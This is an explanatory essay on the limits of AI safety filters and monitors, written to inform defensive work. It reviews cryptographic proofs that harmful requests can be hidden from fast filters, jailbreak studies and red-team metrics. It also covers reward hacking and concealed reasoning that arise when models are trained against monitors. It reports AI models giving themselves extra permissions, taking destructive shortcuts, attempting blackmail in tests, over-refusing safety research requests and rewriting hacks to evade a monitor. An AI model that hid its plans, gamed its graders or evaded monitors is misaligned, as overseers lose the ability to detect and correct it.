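Amer and colleagues don't consider how long a filter takes to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses ideas from cryptography to study filters with limited running time.

The central idea is computational indistinguishability, which means that no program with a limited running time can tell which of two sources a prompt came from much better than by guessing. The prompts from the two sources can still be different. For example, an encrypted message looks like random letters to anyone without the key, even though a computer that tried every key would eventually decrypt it.

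If a filter can't distinguish malicious prompts from innocent ones, it blocks both at almost the same rate. If it blocks 0.1% of innocent prompts, it catches only about 0.1% of malicious ones, and changing the threshold moves both rates together.

To construct such prompts, Ball and colleagues use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long, predictable time to solve. A standard one asks for

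r^(2^t) mod n

The puzzle's answer is the remainder after squaring r t times and dividing by n. If n = 77, r = 2 and t = 100, a solver has to do 100 squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The person who made the puzzle knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so they can use a classical theorem to replace the exponent 2^100 with 16 and get the answer, 9, in only four squarings. Real puzzles use an n too large for anyone else to factor.

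In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in a prompt that looks innocent. Ball and colleagues define a model that finds the puzzle, solves it and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

There are related proofs for stronger filters and for filters on outputs. Each depends on an assumption that cryptographers widely believe but haven't proved.

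| Type of filter | How much computing the filter may do | What the construction needs | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Much less than the model | A model that solves hidden puzzles | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompt filter | Any practical amount | A secret key shared by the model and the attacker | One-way functions exist |
| Prompt filter | Any practical amount | A model with a public key that the attacker uses | Public-key encryption exists |
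| Output filter | More than the model, within practical limits | A standard of harm that the filter can't consult | Time-lock puzzles exist |

"Any practical amount" stands for polynomial time, the usual definition of efficient computation. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

The main theorem is that, for any varied source of innocent prompts, *there exist* an attacker and a model for which no fast filter works. This rules out a general recipe that would produce a fast, reliable prompt filter for any model, using only the ability to send the model prompts and read its answers. The theorem doesn't prove that Claude or GPT is a model for which no fast filter works.

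The output theorem shows that, for any model, there is a second model that runs about as fast and whose outputs are harmful under some standard of harm. No efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart. The standard of harm represents what would happen if someone acted on the answer, which neither the model nor the filter can look up. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients.

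Letting a filter rewrite prompts doesn't solve the problem either. Ball and colleagues prove that hidden requests can survive rewriting if someone can build a watermark (a hidden signal in text) that survives the same edits. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a fully provable watermark of this kind.

### Does safety have to come from inside the model?

Ball and colleagues' theorems support the conclusion that no method of building efficient external filters can guarantee safety for every possible model. They go further than these theorems when they conclude that external filters can't make an AI system safe, and that intelligence can't be separated from judgment, meaning that the system that does the thinking must also decide what is acceptable.

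They concede that the model in their main proof is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography often look contrived until someone exploits them. In 2016, for example, a thief stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed purely theoretical. This is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it isn't evidence that any current model solves hidden puzzles.

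The prompt theorems also don't cover a system that checks outputs. If the model solves the puzzle and then writes dangerous instructions in plain English, an output filter can read them. Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, so their output theorem assumes harm that nobody can recognise in a reasonable time. But a person who wants instructions for a weapon has to be able to read them, and a filter with the same information often can too. The output theorem is more worrying when a model hides harm in its answers without the user's knowledge, or when it shares a secret with the user.

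The assumption that the filter is weaker than the model is also questionable. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with a trusted filter as capable as the model would still use the untrusted model. One answer is that some work, such as solving the SAT problems, is much easier to check than to do, so a filter can check an answer it could never have found. Checking an answer for harm won't always be much easier than producing it, and this is least likely for the long, complicated plans that Ball and colleagues worry about.

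An operator can also design a system in which some of the assumptions don't hold. The construction needs a large variety of innocent prompts, because the attacker hides the puzzle in that variety. A bank's chatbot that accepts only 20 fixed questions leaves almost no room to hide a puzzle, though it is much less useful.

Probes and self-assessments have access to the model's internal computation, so the theorems about outside filters don't directly apply to them, but the theorems don't show that these internal checks would work either. The practical lesson is strongest for people guarding a model they didn't train and can't inspect. They shouldn't rely on a prompt filter alone, and they should distrust any seller who guarantees that one will work.

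### Does ordinary training leave a minimum rate of harm?

Dutt and colleagues try to extend this pessimistic conclusion to ordinary models. They assume that training never makes harmful outputs impossible, that some of the prompts people send have a non-zero chance of getting a harmful answer, and that the filter can query the model at most q times before it selects an output. They argue that for every q there is some c_q > 0 such that every filter of this kind delivers harmful outputs at a rate of at least c_q.

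A filter that can refuse has no unavoidable minimum rate of harmful outputs, because blocking everything brings the rate to zero. A minimum exists only if the filter must deliver one of the model's outputs, since even a perfect judge of harm would fail when every draft is harmful. That minimum can be too small to matter. For example, if half of all drafts are harmful, 16 independent drafts will all be harmful about once in 65,000 attempts.

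The paper only sketches its proofs. One of its supporting theorems concerns specially constructed generators, as in Ball and colleagues' work. Another gives a minimum proportional to d/m, where d measures how complicated the set of harmful outputs is and m is the number of queries the filter makes. That minimum shrinks towards zero as m grows.

In the experiments, the measured rate for a small Llama model fell from 42% with one query to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For the largest Nemotron model, it fell from 24% to 12% and then 9%. The filter behind these figures picked the output with the lowest keyword-based risk score. A good judge of harm would have done far better, unless nearly every output was harmful for some prompts. The levelling off may therefore reflect the crude scoring more than any mathematical limit, and it is weak evidence about trained classifiers. The paper's starting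 point is more useful. If training never makes harmful outputs impossible, there will always be some that a filter could miss.

### Evasion can make answers worse

A filter that sometimes fails can still be worth having if getting past it has drawbacks for the user. One possible drawback is that the model gives worse answers when jailbroken. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They disguised harmless tasks with known answers as harmful ones, used jailbreaks to get the model to answer anyway, and compared its accuracy with the original model's. The best jailbreaks reduced accuracy little or not at all, while others reduced it much more.

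Cunningham and colleagues tested two evasion formats on Claude Opus 4. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 49% with the first and 32.3% with the second. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model therefore kept about half of its advantage over guessing with the first format and only about 15% with the second.

The difference between the two results weakens the case for relying on this damage to the model's performance. An attacker can choose the least damaging format, so the 49% matters more than the 32.3%. Because the gap is so large, Cunningham and colleagues also warned that attackers could probably find formats that do less damage. The average damage from known attacks is a poor guide to how much a patient attacker would have to accept.

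Zhu and colleagues confirmed this concern on newer models by trying 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost only 7.7%. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on every set than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. The percentage lost can therefore be misleading, because an attacker cares about how capable the model still is.

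The strongest attack was the automated one from the UK AI Security Institute. Opus 4.6 lost about 2% of its accuracy under this attack. In a separate test on three Claude models, the attack got 92–100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's deployed classifier. The sample is small, but success rates this high are unlikely to be due to luck. Zhu and colleagues found no sign that the automated attack damaged the answers more as it got better at evading the filter.

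Small losses add up over a long task. In the simple ten-step model from the first Constitutional Classifiers paper, a beginner who has a 0.95 probability of completing each step finishes all ten 60% of the time. If a jailbreak reduced that probability by 33.1%, the beginner would finish about 1% of the time. With a 7.7% reduction, the beginner would finish 27% of the time, and with a 2% reduction, 49%. This assumes that losses on exam questions carry over to practical steps, which nobody has shown.

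There is some evidence that jailbreaks reduce a model's performance more on harder work. Performance fell more on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test where the model worked as an agent, a smaller group of jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. The study covered only Claude models and used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on this loss when they argue that a model is safe to release. That seems right, since the attack that best evaded the filter reduced accuracy very little.

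### Filters can still buy time

The better argument for imperfect filters is that they can make attacks take more time and skill. The UK AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, described an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Davies credited such improvements to developers' effort and investment, for instance in separate classifiers, and found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack.

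Several hours of work is enough to discourage a curious user, but not a determined group. Not every attacker has to spend that long, because once someone shares a universal jailbreak, others can use it with little effort. Retraining the filter can force attackers to start the search again, so updating it quickly may matter as much as how strong it is at launch. An automated search also has to send many requests, which account monitoring may detect.

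Attackers can also switch to another company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) tested how much it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. Fable's filters do little to stop someone who can get the same help from a model with weaker filters.

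### How to read a robustness figure

A figure such as "98.6% of attacks blocked" usually comes from a fixed collection of recorded attacks, often written against a different system. Developers can use the collection to compare two filters under the same conditions and rerun it after every change. But it doesn't test the filter against a real attacker, who sees an attack blocked and keeps changing it until something works. When people could adapt their attacks, they eventually found a serious weakness in each of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

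Hours of testing give some idea of how hard people tried, but they aren't directly comparable. The red-teaming of Anthropic's production system took an estimated 1,736 hours, which is about 43 forty-hour weeks for one person or a little over four weeks for ten. Researchers estimated that total from server logs, whereas testers reported the times for individual discoveries, such as 30 or 100 hours. An hour of work by a specialist with automated tools also accomplishes much more than an hour by a beginner.

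The denominator of a vulnerability rate, such as a query count, depends on a judgment about who was really attacking. To exclude people who were using the free access for something else, Cunningham and colleagues counted only testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This rule is sensible, but it would also exclude a tester so good that the filter rarely caught them, though there probably weren't many such people.

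Payment affects what testers look for and what they report. Anthropic offered maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. For the later systems, it increased the rewards for attacks that worked on many questions and reduced those for narrower attacks. This encouraged testers to look for universal jailbreaks, which were the main concern, but gave them less reason to report a method that worked on only two questions. Someone who could make more money from a jailbreak elsewhere, or who wanted to use it, might not report it.

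The choice of testers can completely change the result. For example, experts outside Anthropic's bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

A jailbreak time also applies only to the subject the testers attacked. Davies reported that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer could truthfully advertise the 5-hour figure, but a reader worried about fraud would learn almost nothing from it.

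## What happens when a generator is trained against its own filter?

A filter that only blocks outputs leaves the generator unchanged, so the generator is just as likely to write a harmful answer again after the filter has blocked it. But developers can also use the filter's decisions to train the generator. The simplest way is to retrain it on the outputs that the filter accepted. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the generator writes many answers, a program scores them, with a penalty for any that the filter flags, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

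Either method can make the generator less harmful. But the remaining harmful outputs will mostly be ones the filter misses, and the flag rate won't show this.

### Retraining on what the filter accepts

Suppose 9% of a generator's outputs are obviously harmful and another 1% are subtly harmful. The filter blocks 90% of the obviously harmful outputs, 10% of the subtly harmful ones, and none of the harmless ones. Each round of retraining makes the generator exactly match the distribution of outputs that passed the filter.

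In the first round, the filter passes a tenth of the obvious harm and nine tenths of the subtle harm, each amounting to 0.9% of all outputs. It also passes the harmless 90%, so 91.8% of outputs pass. Dividing each share by 0.918 gives its share in the new generator, where each kind of harm makes up 0.98% of outputs.

| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious harm | 9% | 0.98% | 0.10% |
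| Subtle harm | 1% | 0.98% | 0.89% |
| All harm | 10% | 1.96% | 0.99% |
| Flag rate | 8.2% | 0.98% | 0.18% |
| Share of harm that the filter catches | 82% | 50% | 18% |
| Harmful share of what users receive | 1.96% | 0.99% | 0.81% |

After two rounds, the generator produces about a tenth as many harmful outputs, and nine tenths of those that remain are subtle. The flag rate has fallen much further, by a factor of 46, so the filter is no longer a useful measure of how harmful the generator is. An operator who still believed that the filter caught 82% of harm would estimate that 0.22% of outputs were harmful, when the true figure is 0.99%.

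Each further round removes only about a tenth of the remaining subtle harm, so another tenfold reduction would take about 22 rounds.

Real filters also have false positives, and retraining builds these into the generator. If a filter wrongly blocks half of all answers about drug overdoses, the generator will write roughly a quarter as many after two rounds of retraining, and switching off the filter will no longer restore the missing answers.

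### When harmful answers score higher

Subtle harm became slightly rarer in the example because nothing in the training favoured it. Training would favour it if harmful outputs earned higher scores. For instance, a coding model that cheats on its tests may pass more of them than one that tries to solve the problems. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score.

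Suppose harmful outputs score better, so that each one that passes the filter counts twice in retraining. Each round then multiplies obvious harm by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and subtle harm by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, relative to harmless outputs. After ten rounds, subtle harm makes up about 80% of all outputs. The flag rate falls below 1% along the way, then returns to 8.0%, almost exactly where it started, although there is now eight times as much harm.

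The filter is the same in both examples. It helps when undetected harm earns nothing extra, and it fails badly when undetected harm pays.

### Generative adversarial networks

In a generative adversarial network, the developers want the generator to defeat its filter, the discriminator. For each example x, such as a photograph, the discriminator estimates the probability D(x) that it is real. Training pushes the discriminator to raise the following quantity and the generator to lower it:

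average of ln D(x) over real examples + average of ln(1 − D(x)) over generated ones

For a given generator, the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

where p_real and p_gen are the probabilities of x among real and generated examples. Suppose people wearing glasses appear in 30% of the real photographs and 10% of the generated ones. If nothing else distinguishes the pictures, the best discriminator gives a picture with glasses a 75% chance of being real, so the generator can fool it more often by producing more of them. Once the generator also reaches 30%, the estimate drops to 50%. A generator that matched the real photographs in every respect would reduce the discriminator to guessing.

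That would be a success. But an operator still needs a safety filter after training, and if the filter stops firing, the harm may be gone or the filter may be unable to detect it.

A discriminator also has two advantages over most safety filters. It keeps training, so if the generator produces a strange image that the discriminator mistakenly classifies as real, the next round can correct the mistake. It also needs no manual labeling, because the software records which pictures came from the generator. To update a safety filter in the same way, someone would have to find the harmful outputs that it had missed. Even with these advantages, the generator and discriminator can be hard to train together, and the generator may end up producing only a few kinds of picture that the current discriminator happens to misclassify.

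### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when training penalises this text. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks in which it could cheat, and used another language model as a monitor to check its reasoning for signs of cheating. The monitor worked well at first because the model often wrote down its plan to cheat. They then added a penalty for reasoning that the monitor flagged.

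With the penalty, the model could keep cheating without stating its plan. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) summarise this finding in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, writing that a penalty can fail to suppress the behaviour and can lead to obfuscated reasoning. This can happen because the model can avoid the penalty without lowering its task score by not mentioning the cheating, whereas not cheating would lower the score.

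Later experiments with small open models reproduced the effect, and the concealment carried over to kinds of questions absent from the training. Those models didn't need to reason to cheat, but concealment may be harder for a model that has to work out a complicated plan in writing.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor may not fully prevent the problem either. Wong and colleagues cite work by Drori and others in which penalties on the final output alone made the reasoning less informative. One possible cause is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, so a habit learned in one can spread to the other. Another is that reasoning that openly plans to cheat tends to lead to an answer the monitor flags, so training makes that reasoning rarer too.

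### Penalising the output

Wong and colleagues experimented on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its written reasoning switched off. In the main setting, the model solved programming problems but could replace the function that tested its code with one that always reported success. Without a monitor, all ten training runs ended in reward hacking.

A monitor that is right 90% of the time should be enough to make honesty pay. A successful hack earns 3.5 points, and a flag costs 3. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns an average of

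3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns 0.5 points for code that compiles and another 3 if it is correct, which happens about 35% of the time. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, the average is

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Hacking therefore earns more reward only if the model finds a kind of hack that the monitor catches less than 75% of the time, assuming the false positive rate doesn't change.

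With real monitors, the models found such hacks. Wong and colleagues tested an activation probe and a judge, which was a much larger language model with written instructions. Most runs still ended in hacking with either one. The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some correct verdicts. Simulated monitors with 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. A real monitor repeats its mistakes on the same kind of text, so a generator can learn to exploit them, while random errors have no pattern to learn.

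When the model was trained against the judge, its hacks included more reassuring text. Explanations followed the code in 29% of hacks, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs, and printed test results with labels appeared in 21%, also compared with 5%. But each feature correlated only very weakly with the judge's errors, so none explains much of the failure by itself.

The probe failed in two stages. At first, the model wrote hacks that the probe had misjudged from the start. Later, once hacking was common, the model's activations shifted. Wong and colleagues detected this by using the probe to score the same text with activations from the trained model and from the original one. The trained model's activations gave lower scores.

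Dropping flagged answers from the training data, instead of penalising them, prevented the shift in activations because the model never received a penalty that it could reduce by shifting its activations. But some runs still learned hacks that the probe missed, much as subtle harm spread in the doubled example. With the judge as the filter, dropping answers was no better than penalising them.

Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better but shifted the activations more. At the most extreme setting, where the penalty was twice the reward for correct code and rose with the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers. Easier problems helped because honest attempts earned points more often. On the easiest set, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking.

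Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks. They lowered the thresholds, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and either used a more capable judge or dropped answers flagged by the probe. On medical questions, both improved monitors cut false agreement with the patient to the level of a model trained without a reward for it. On short biographies, where the reward encouraged invented facts, the improved judge eliminated them but the improved probe barely reduced them. That probe had caught 68% of the bad examples in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the generator learned.

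These experiments used one small model and loopholes that the researchers had planted or knew about. They are good evidence that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts its performance during training, but weaker evidence about how often large commercial models learn to evade their monitors.

### Probes that keep learning

A probe may work better if, like a discriminator, it is updated as the generator changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares fixed probes with probes that the researchers updated after every training step. The generators were two open models that complied with harmful requests and a third that often lied under pressure. Training pushed each generator's activations towards the harmless or honest side of the probe, with a second term in the loss to limit other changes.

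The models quickly learned to evade the fixed probes. The probes no longer detected any fault, but the models' answers still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Updated probes made the answers less harmful. In the honesty experiment, the share of answers counted as honest rose from 47% to 63% with a single linear probe and to 75% with a set of them, while the model did about as well as before on general tests.

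The researchers then trained new probes from scratch to see whether the generators had become harder to monitor. For harmfulness, the new probes had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. The AUC for dishonesty stayed at 0.98 to 0.99. The main test used a fixed collection of labelled texts, so it shows that the models still represent the difference between harmful and harmless writing, but not how many of a retrained model's own remaining harmful answers a probe would catch.

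The retrained models also almost never refused harmful requests outright, and many of their answers were garbled. Asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". The probe penalised signs of harm but provided no information about what a good answer looked like. Models trained for honesty, however, gave coherent answers that challenged the false claims in the prompt.

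Unlike a discriminator, these probes always learned from the same labelled texts, though the researchers refitted them as the generator's activations changed. This refitting corrects for the shift in activations that Wong and colleagues saw, but it can't teach the probes about a new kind of harmful text.

The effect of training against a probe also depends on how the probe's scores are used. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested two methods. The first trained the model to prefer whichever of two answers a probe scored as better, and probes could still detect toxicity well afterwards. When a text classifier scored the answers instead, probes became much worse at detection, so leaving probes out of training did not preserve their ability to detect toxicity. The second method added the probe's score directly to the training loss. There, using a probe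 had no such advantage, and the model partly evaded detection by probes.

Some researchers deliberately use probes as a source of reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make factually correct claims by rewarding outputs that probes rated well. Wong and colleagues note that many studies of this kind apply the probe to activations from a frozen copy of the model. The generator can then influence the probe only through the text it writes, because changing its own activations doesn't affect the copy. It can still learn to write text that the probe misjudges.

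### What developers say they do

*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, an article in The Indian Express, describes guidelines for reinforcement learning that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026. The guidelines say that automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't reward the model for hiding its plans. They also say that graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and that a separate monitoring system should check for dangerous actions and be able to pause the run.

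This avoids the penalty that Baker and colleagues tested but leaves the pressure on outputs that Drori and others studied, so OpenAI has reason to check whether the reasoning stays informative. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it measures, during training and again before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

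Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), reports that the outside evaluation group Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will assess claims including that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. It will publish its conclusions, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence.

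Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists two exceptions to the company's policy of not training against monitors that read a model's reasoning or activations. Filters that had access to the reasoning had screened some of the training examples taken from earlier models. More seriously, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the scoring software in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, mainly in office work and the use of graphical software.

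Anthropic doesn't know how much this error affected the model, but thinks it could plausibly have had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one test of whether a model can carry out a hidden task unnoticed, the success rate in transcripts with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8%. But the error also affected the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, so comparing the two models can't show whether it caused the rise.

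### Monitors kept out of training

A held-out monitor is one whose verdicts are never used in training. Suppose the developers in the first example had a second, held-out monitor that caught 60% of both obvious and subtle harm. It would have flagged 6% of outputs at the start and 0.59% after two rounds, a tenfold fall that matches the true fall in harm.

The second monitor works because its errors are independent of the first one's. If it also missed most subtle harm, it would be misleading in the same way. Wong and colleagues tested this by showing the hacks from three of their runs to three judges that were not used in training. The training judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%, and the other judges' accuracy by 30% to 34%. All four were language models given the same instructions, which probably made their weaknesses more alike. A held-out probe, or people reading a sample of outputs, might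 have lost less accuracy.

Anthropic tested its training monitor against deliberate evasion. A key part of the monitor detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to raise a serious alert. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor reliably caught. After one attempt at each, all of them would still have raised the alert. But when the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's explanations between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the alert threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train against the monitor, and the result is a good reason to keep avoiding such training.

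### The case for training on known faults

A strict rule against training on a monitor's findings leaves known faults in the model. Nearly all safety training, including Constitutional AI, works by finding bad behaviour and training it away. In the first example, if the filter only blocked answers, 1.96% of those reaching users would be harmful indefinitely, while two rounds of retraining would cut this to 0.81%. Retraining didn't add to the subtle harm, which was there from the beginning, so it is worth it for an operator who has another way to measure harm.

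Anthropic has chosen not to correct some known issues, such as whistleblowing, where a model reports apparent wrongdoing on its own initiative. It says it hasn't done the work needed to understand their causes, and a fix without that understanding might only change how the model behaves in tests.

When Anthropic does act on a monitor's findings, it tries to fix the cause instead of penalising the flagged output. If a model has exploited a faulty test, for example, engineers repair the test. When Claude refused too many requests about AI safety research, Anthropic traced the problem to an imbalance between existing datasets and corrected the imbalance, without training on safety research requests.

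Mythos Preview posed a harder problem, because in early internal use it sometimes gave itself extra permissions or took destructive shortcuts. Anthropic built new training tasks that tempted the model to do this and penalised it when it did. These tasks gave no reward for finishing the job, so a concealed shortcut brought no extra reward. This removes the doubling that made subtle harm spread in the second example. The penalty still applies only to behaviour the grader detects, so some subtle cases could survive.

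Even developers who never train on a monitor can overfit to it by repeatedly changing the model until the monitor stops objecting. Suppose a final test has a 5% chance of passing a model that still has the fault. If the developers try 20 fixes that don't work and run the test after each, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

To limit this, Anthropic separates the data for finding, measuring and fixing a problem. When a held-out monitor or audit finds a fault, staff build a small separate test that reproduces it and try their fixes on that test. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that differs from both. Earlier Claude models had attempted blackmail in some tests, and finding a fix that met these conditions took several months.

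## Does an inhibitory filter differ in kind from a learned classifier?

The monitors in those training experiments were learned classifiers, and the generators ended up producing the outputs that the monitors misjudged. An inhibitory filter, which can only stop an output, can also be a learned classifier, even though it sounds simpler and harder to get around. The word "inhibitory" describes what the filter can do, regardless of whether its rule was learned. When the filter acts is a separate question.

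Whether a filter is learned, whether it blocks answers, and when it runs are independent properties. A word list and a trained classifier can both block a finished answer, although a person wrote the list and the classifier learned its rule from examples. The same classifier can also score answers without blocking any, for instance to decide which conversations staff should read first. An operator can run either filter on the finished answer or on each sentence as the generator produces it.

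### Minsky's suppressors and censors

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote about inhibition in the human mind for decades. In *Negative Expertise* (1994), he argued that much of an expert's skill is knowing what not to do. Such knowledge is hard to study because it never shows in behaviour. Someone who decides to leave a room doesn't think of jumping out of the window, so there is nothing for an observer to see or for the person to report.

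*From Pain to Suffering* (2005), a draft chapter of Minsky's book *The Emotion Machine*, calls the mental processes that recognise mistakes "Critics". The word is broader here than in the rest of this subject, because many of these Critics only inhibit. Minsky distinguishes several by when they act. In the case of touching a flame, a corrector warns you once your hand is already moving, which may be too late. A suppressor vetoes the action while you are still considering it. A censor acts so early that the idea of touching the flame never occurs to you.

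Suppressors are safer than correctors, but both slow you down because you then have to think of something else to do. *Suppressors*, a section of Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986), calls it inefficient to reach a bad state and then backtrack. A censor avoids the delay by redirecting thought to an acceptable alternative.

A censor has much more to learn than a suppressor, though. As the section *Censors* explains, the further back you go, the more ways there are to reach an unwanted state of mind, and the censor has to recognise all of them. If each state can follow from any of three others, a censor that acts three steps earlier than a suppressor has to recognise 27 states instead of one. It also needs a record of what the mind was doing just before each mistake, whereas a suppressor only needs to know which states are undesirable.

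In an earlier essay, *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious* (1980), Minsky weighed the two designs differently. A suppressor is easy to start building because it only has to stop the bad thought when it appears, but that doesn't prevent the thought from coming back. A censor is harder to start, but once it recognises the state that comes before the thought, the next step is easier, because that state usually leads to several options and removing one leaves the others.

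Minsky also argued that inhibiting a faulty skill can be safer than repairing it. Other skills may depend on the faulty one, so changing it could break them. Inhibition leaves it alone and adds exceptions for the situations where it fails. An operator can make the same argument for putting a filter around a model instead of retraining it. The danger is adding too many exceptions. Minsky thought some experts know so many ways for a project to go wrong that they struggle to explore new ideas.

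Minsky was conjecturing about minds and offered little experimental evidence. His account is useful here mainly because it distinguishes when an intervention happens from what it does.

### How far the comparison with AI filters goes

An output filter closely resembles Minsky's suppressor. It blocks a bad answer after the answer has been generated, and the system then has to refuse or generate another draft. Discarding drafts is the backtracking that Minsky wanted to avoid.

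An activation probe looks more like a censor, because it reads the generator's internal states and can detect a harmful request before the model has written anything. The production probes described earlier have some of a censor's early information, but they act like suppressors, by stopping the answer or calling another classifier.

Minsky's censor redirects thought, and other techniques do this better than a probe. Banning a word at each step of generation makes the model continue with different words. Developers can also steer a model away from a subject by adding numbers to its activations. Refusal training comes closest in effect because it makes a harmful answer less likely to begin, but it changes the generator, which Minsky's added Critics were meant to avoid.

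The comparison also fails on memory, because Minsky expected a censor to accumulate a large store of earlier states, while a linear probe stores only one set of weights for all harmful texts. The probe can therefore catch harmful texts that were not in its training data, but it also flags some harmless scientific text.

Minsky anticipated one weakness of filters in his essay on jokes. The essay starts from Sigmund Freud's theory that jokes get forbidden thoughts past mental censors, which respond only to the innocent surface meaning. An attacker who disguises an answer from an output classifier exploits a similar weakness. Minsky added that censors learn, which is why a joke is less funny the second time. A classifier learns in roughly the same way when developers retrain it on a newly discovered attack, although a deployed filter doesn't usually update itself after each mistake.

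### What a pure veto can and can't do

The simplest argument for a difference in kind is that a veto has no way to propose anything. If A₁ is the set of outputs that one hard filter accepts, A₂ the set that another accepts, and so on, then the outputs that can pass all n filters are

A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

Each new filter can only shrink the set of allowed outputs, so adding a veto on bomb recipes can't accidentally unblock poison recipes. Retraining a single classifier doesn't guarantee this, as the Qwen Team's experiment with the mix of training examples showed.

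The guarantee covers which outputs can pass, but not how often each appears, because retrying after a rejection makes the remaining outputs more likely.

Retrying also lets a filter determine what users see, so its effects are purely inhibitory only if the operator limits retries. Suppose 1% of a travel assistant's answers recommend a particular hotel, and someone installs a filter that rejects every other answer. With unlimited retries, the system generates about 100 drafts per answer and every user hears about the hotel, even though the filter itself generates no text. If the system instead refuses after one rejection, 99% of users get a refusal, and the operator will notice immediately.

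A pure veto also works only when stopping is safe. A chatbot can nearly always refuse, but a car travelling at speed can't decline to choose an action. An agent that halts partway through moving a company's database may cause more damage than one that finishes.

### Rules that come with a proof

A stronger argument concerns rules that a person can state exactly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a component called a shield, which keeps a learning agent within a formal safety rule during and after training. The agent learns from rewards as usual, and the shield intervenes only when an action could lead to a violation.

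One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. Each time the valve changes position, it must stay there for three seconds. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out.

A filter that vetoed only actions that would break a rule immediately might let the agent open the valve at 97 litres. One second later the level could be 99 litres. Leaving the valve open could then make the tank overflow, and closing it would break the three-second rule. To avoid this, the shield never allows the valve to open above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres.

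The software finds this limit by treating the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. It combines the safety rule with a simplified description of how the environment can behave. For the tank, this gives a game with 602 states. The software then finds the winning region W, the states from which the agent can stay safe forever whatever the environment does. One way to do this is to start with all the safe states and repeatedly remove any from which the environment can force a violation, until no more can be removed.

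In state g, after observing l, the shield allows the actions

{ a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }

where δ gives the next state. In Minsky's terms, the states outside W that haven't yet broken a rule are the early states a censor has to recognise. His censor would have to learn them from past mistakes, but a shield calculates them in advance.

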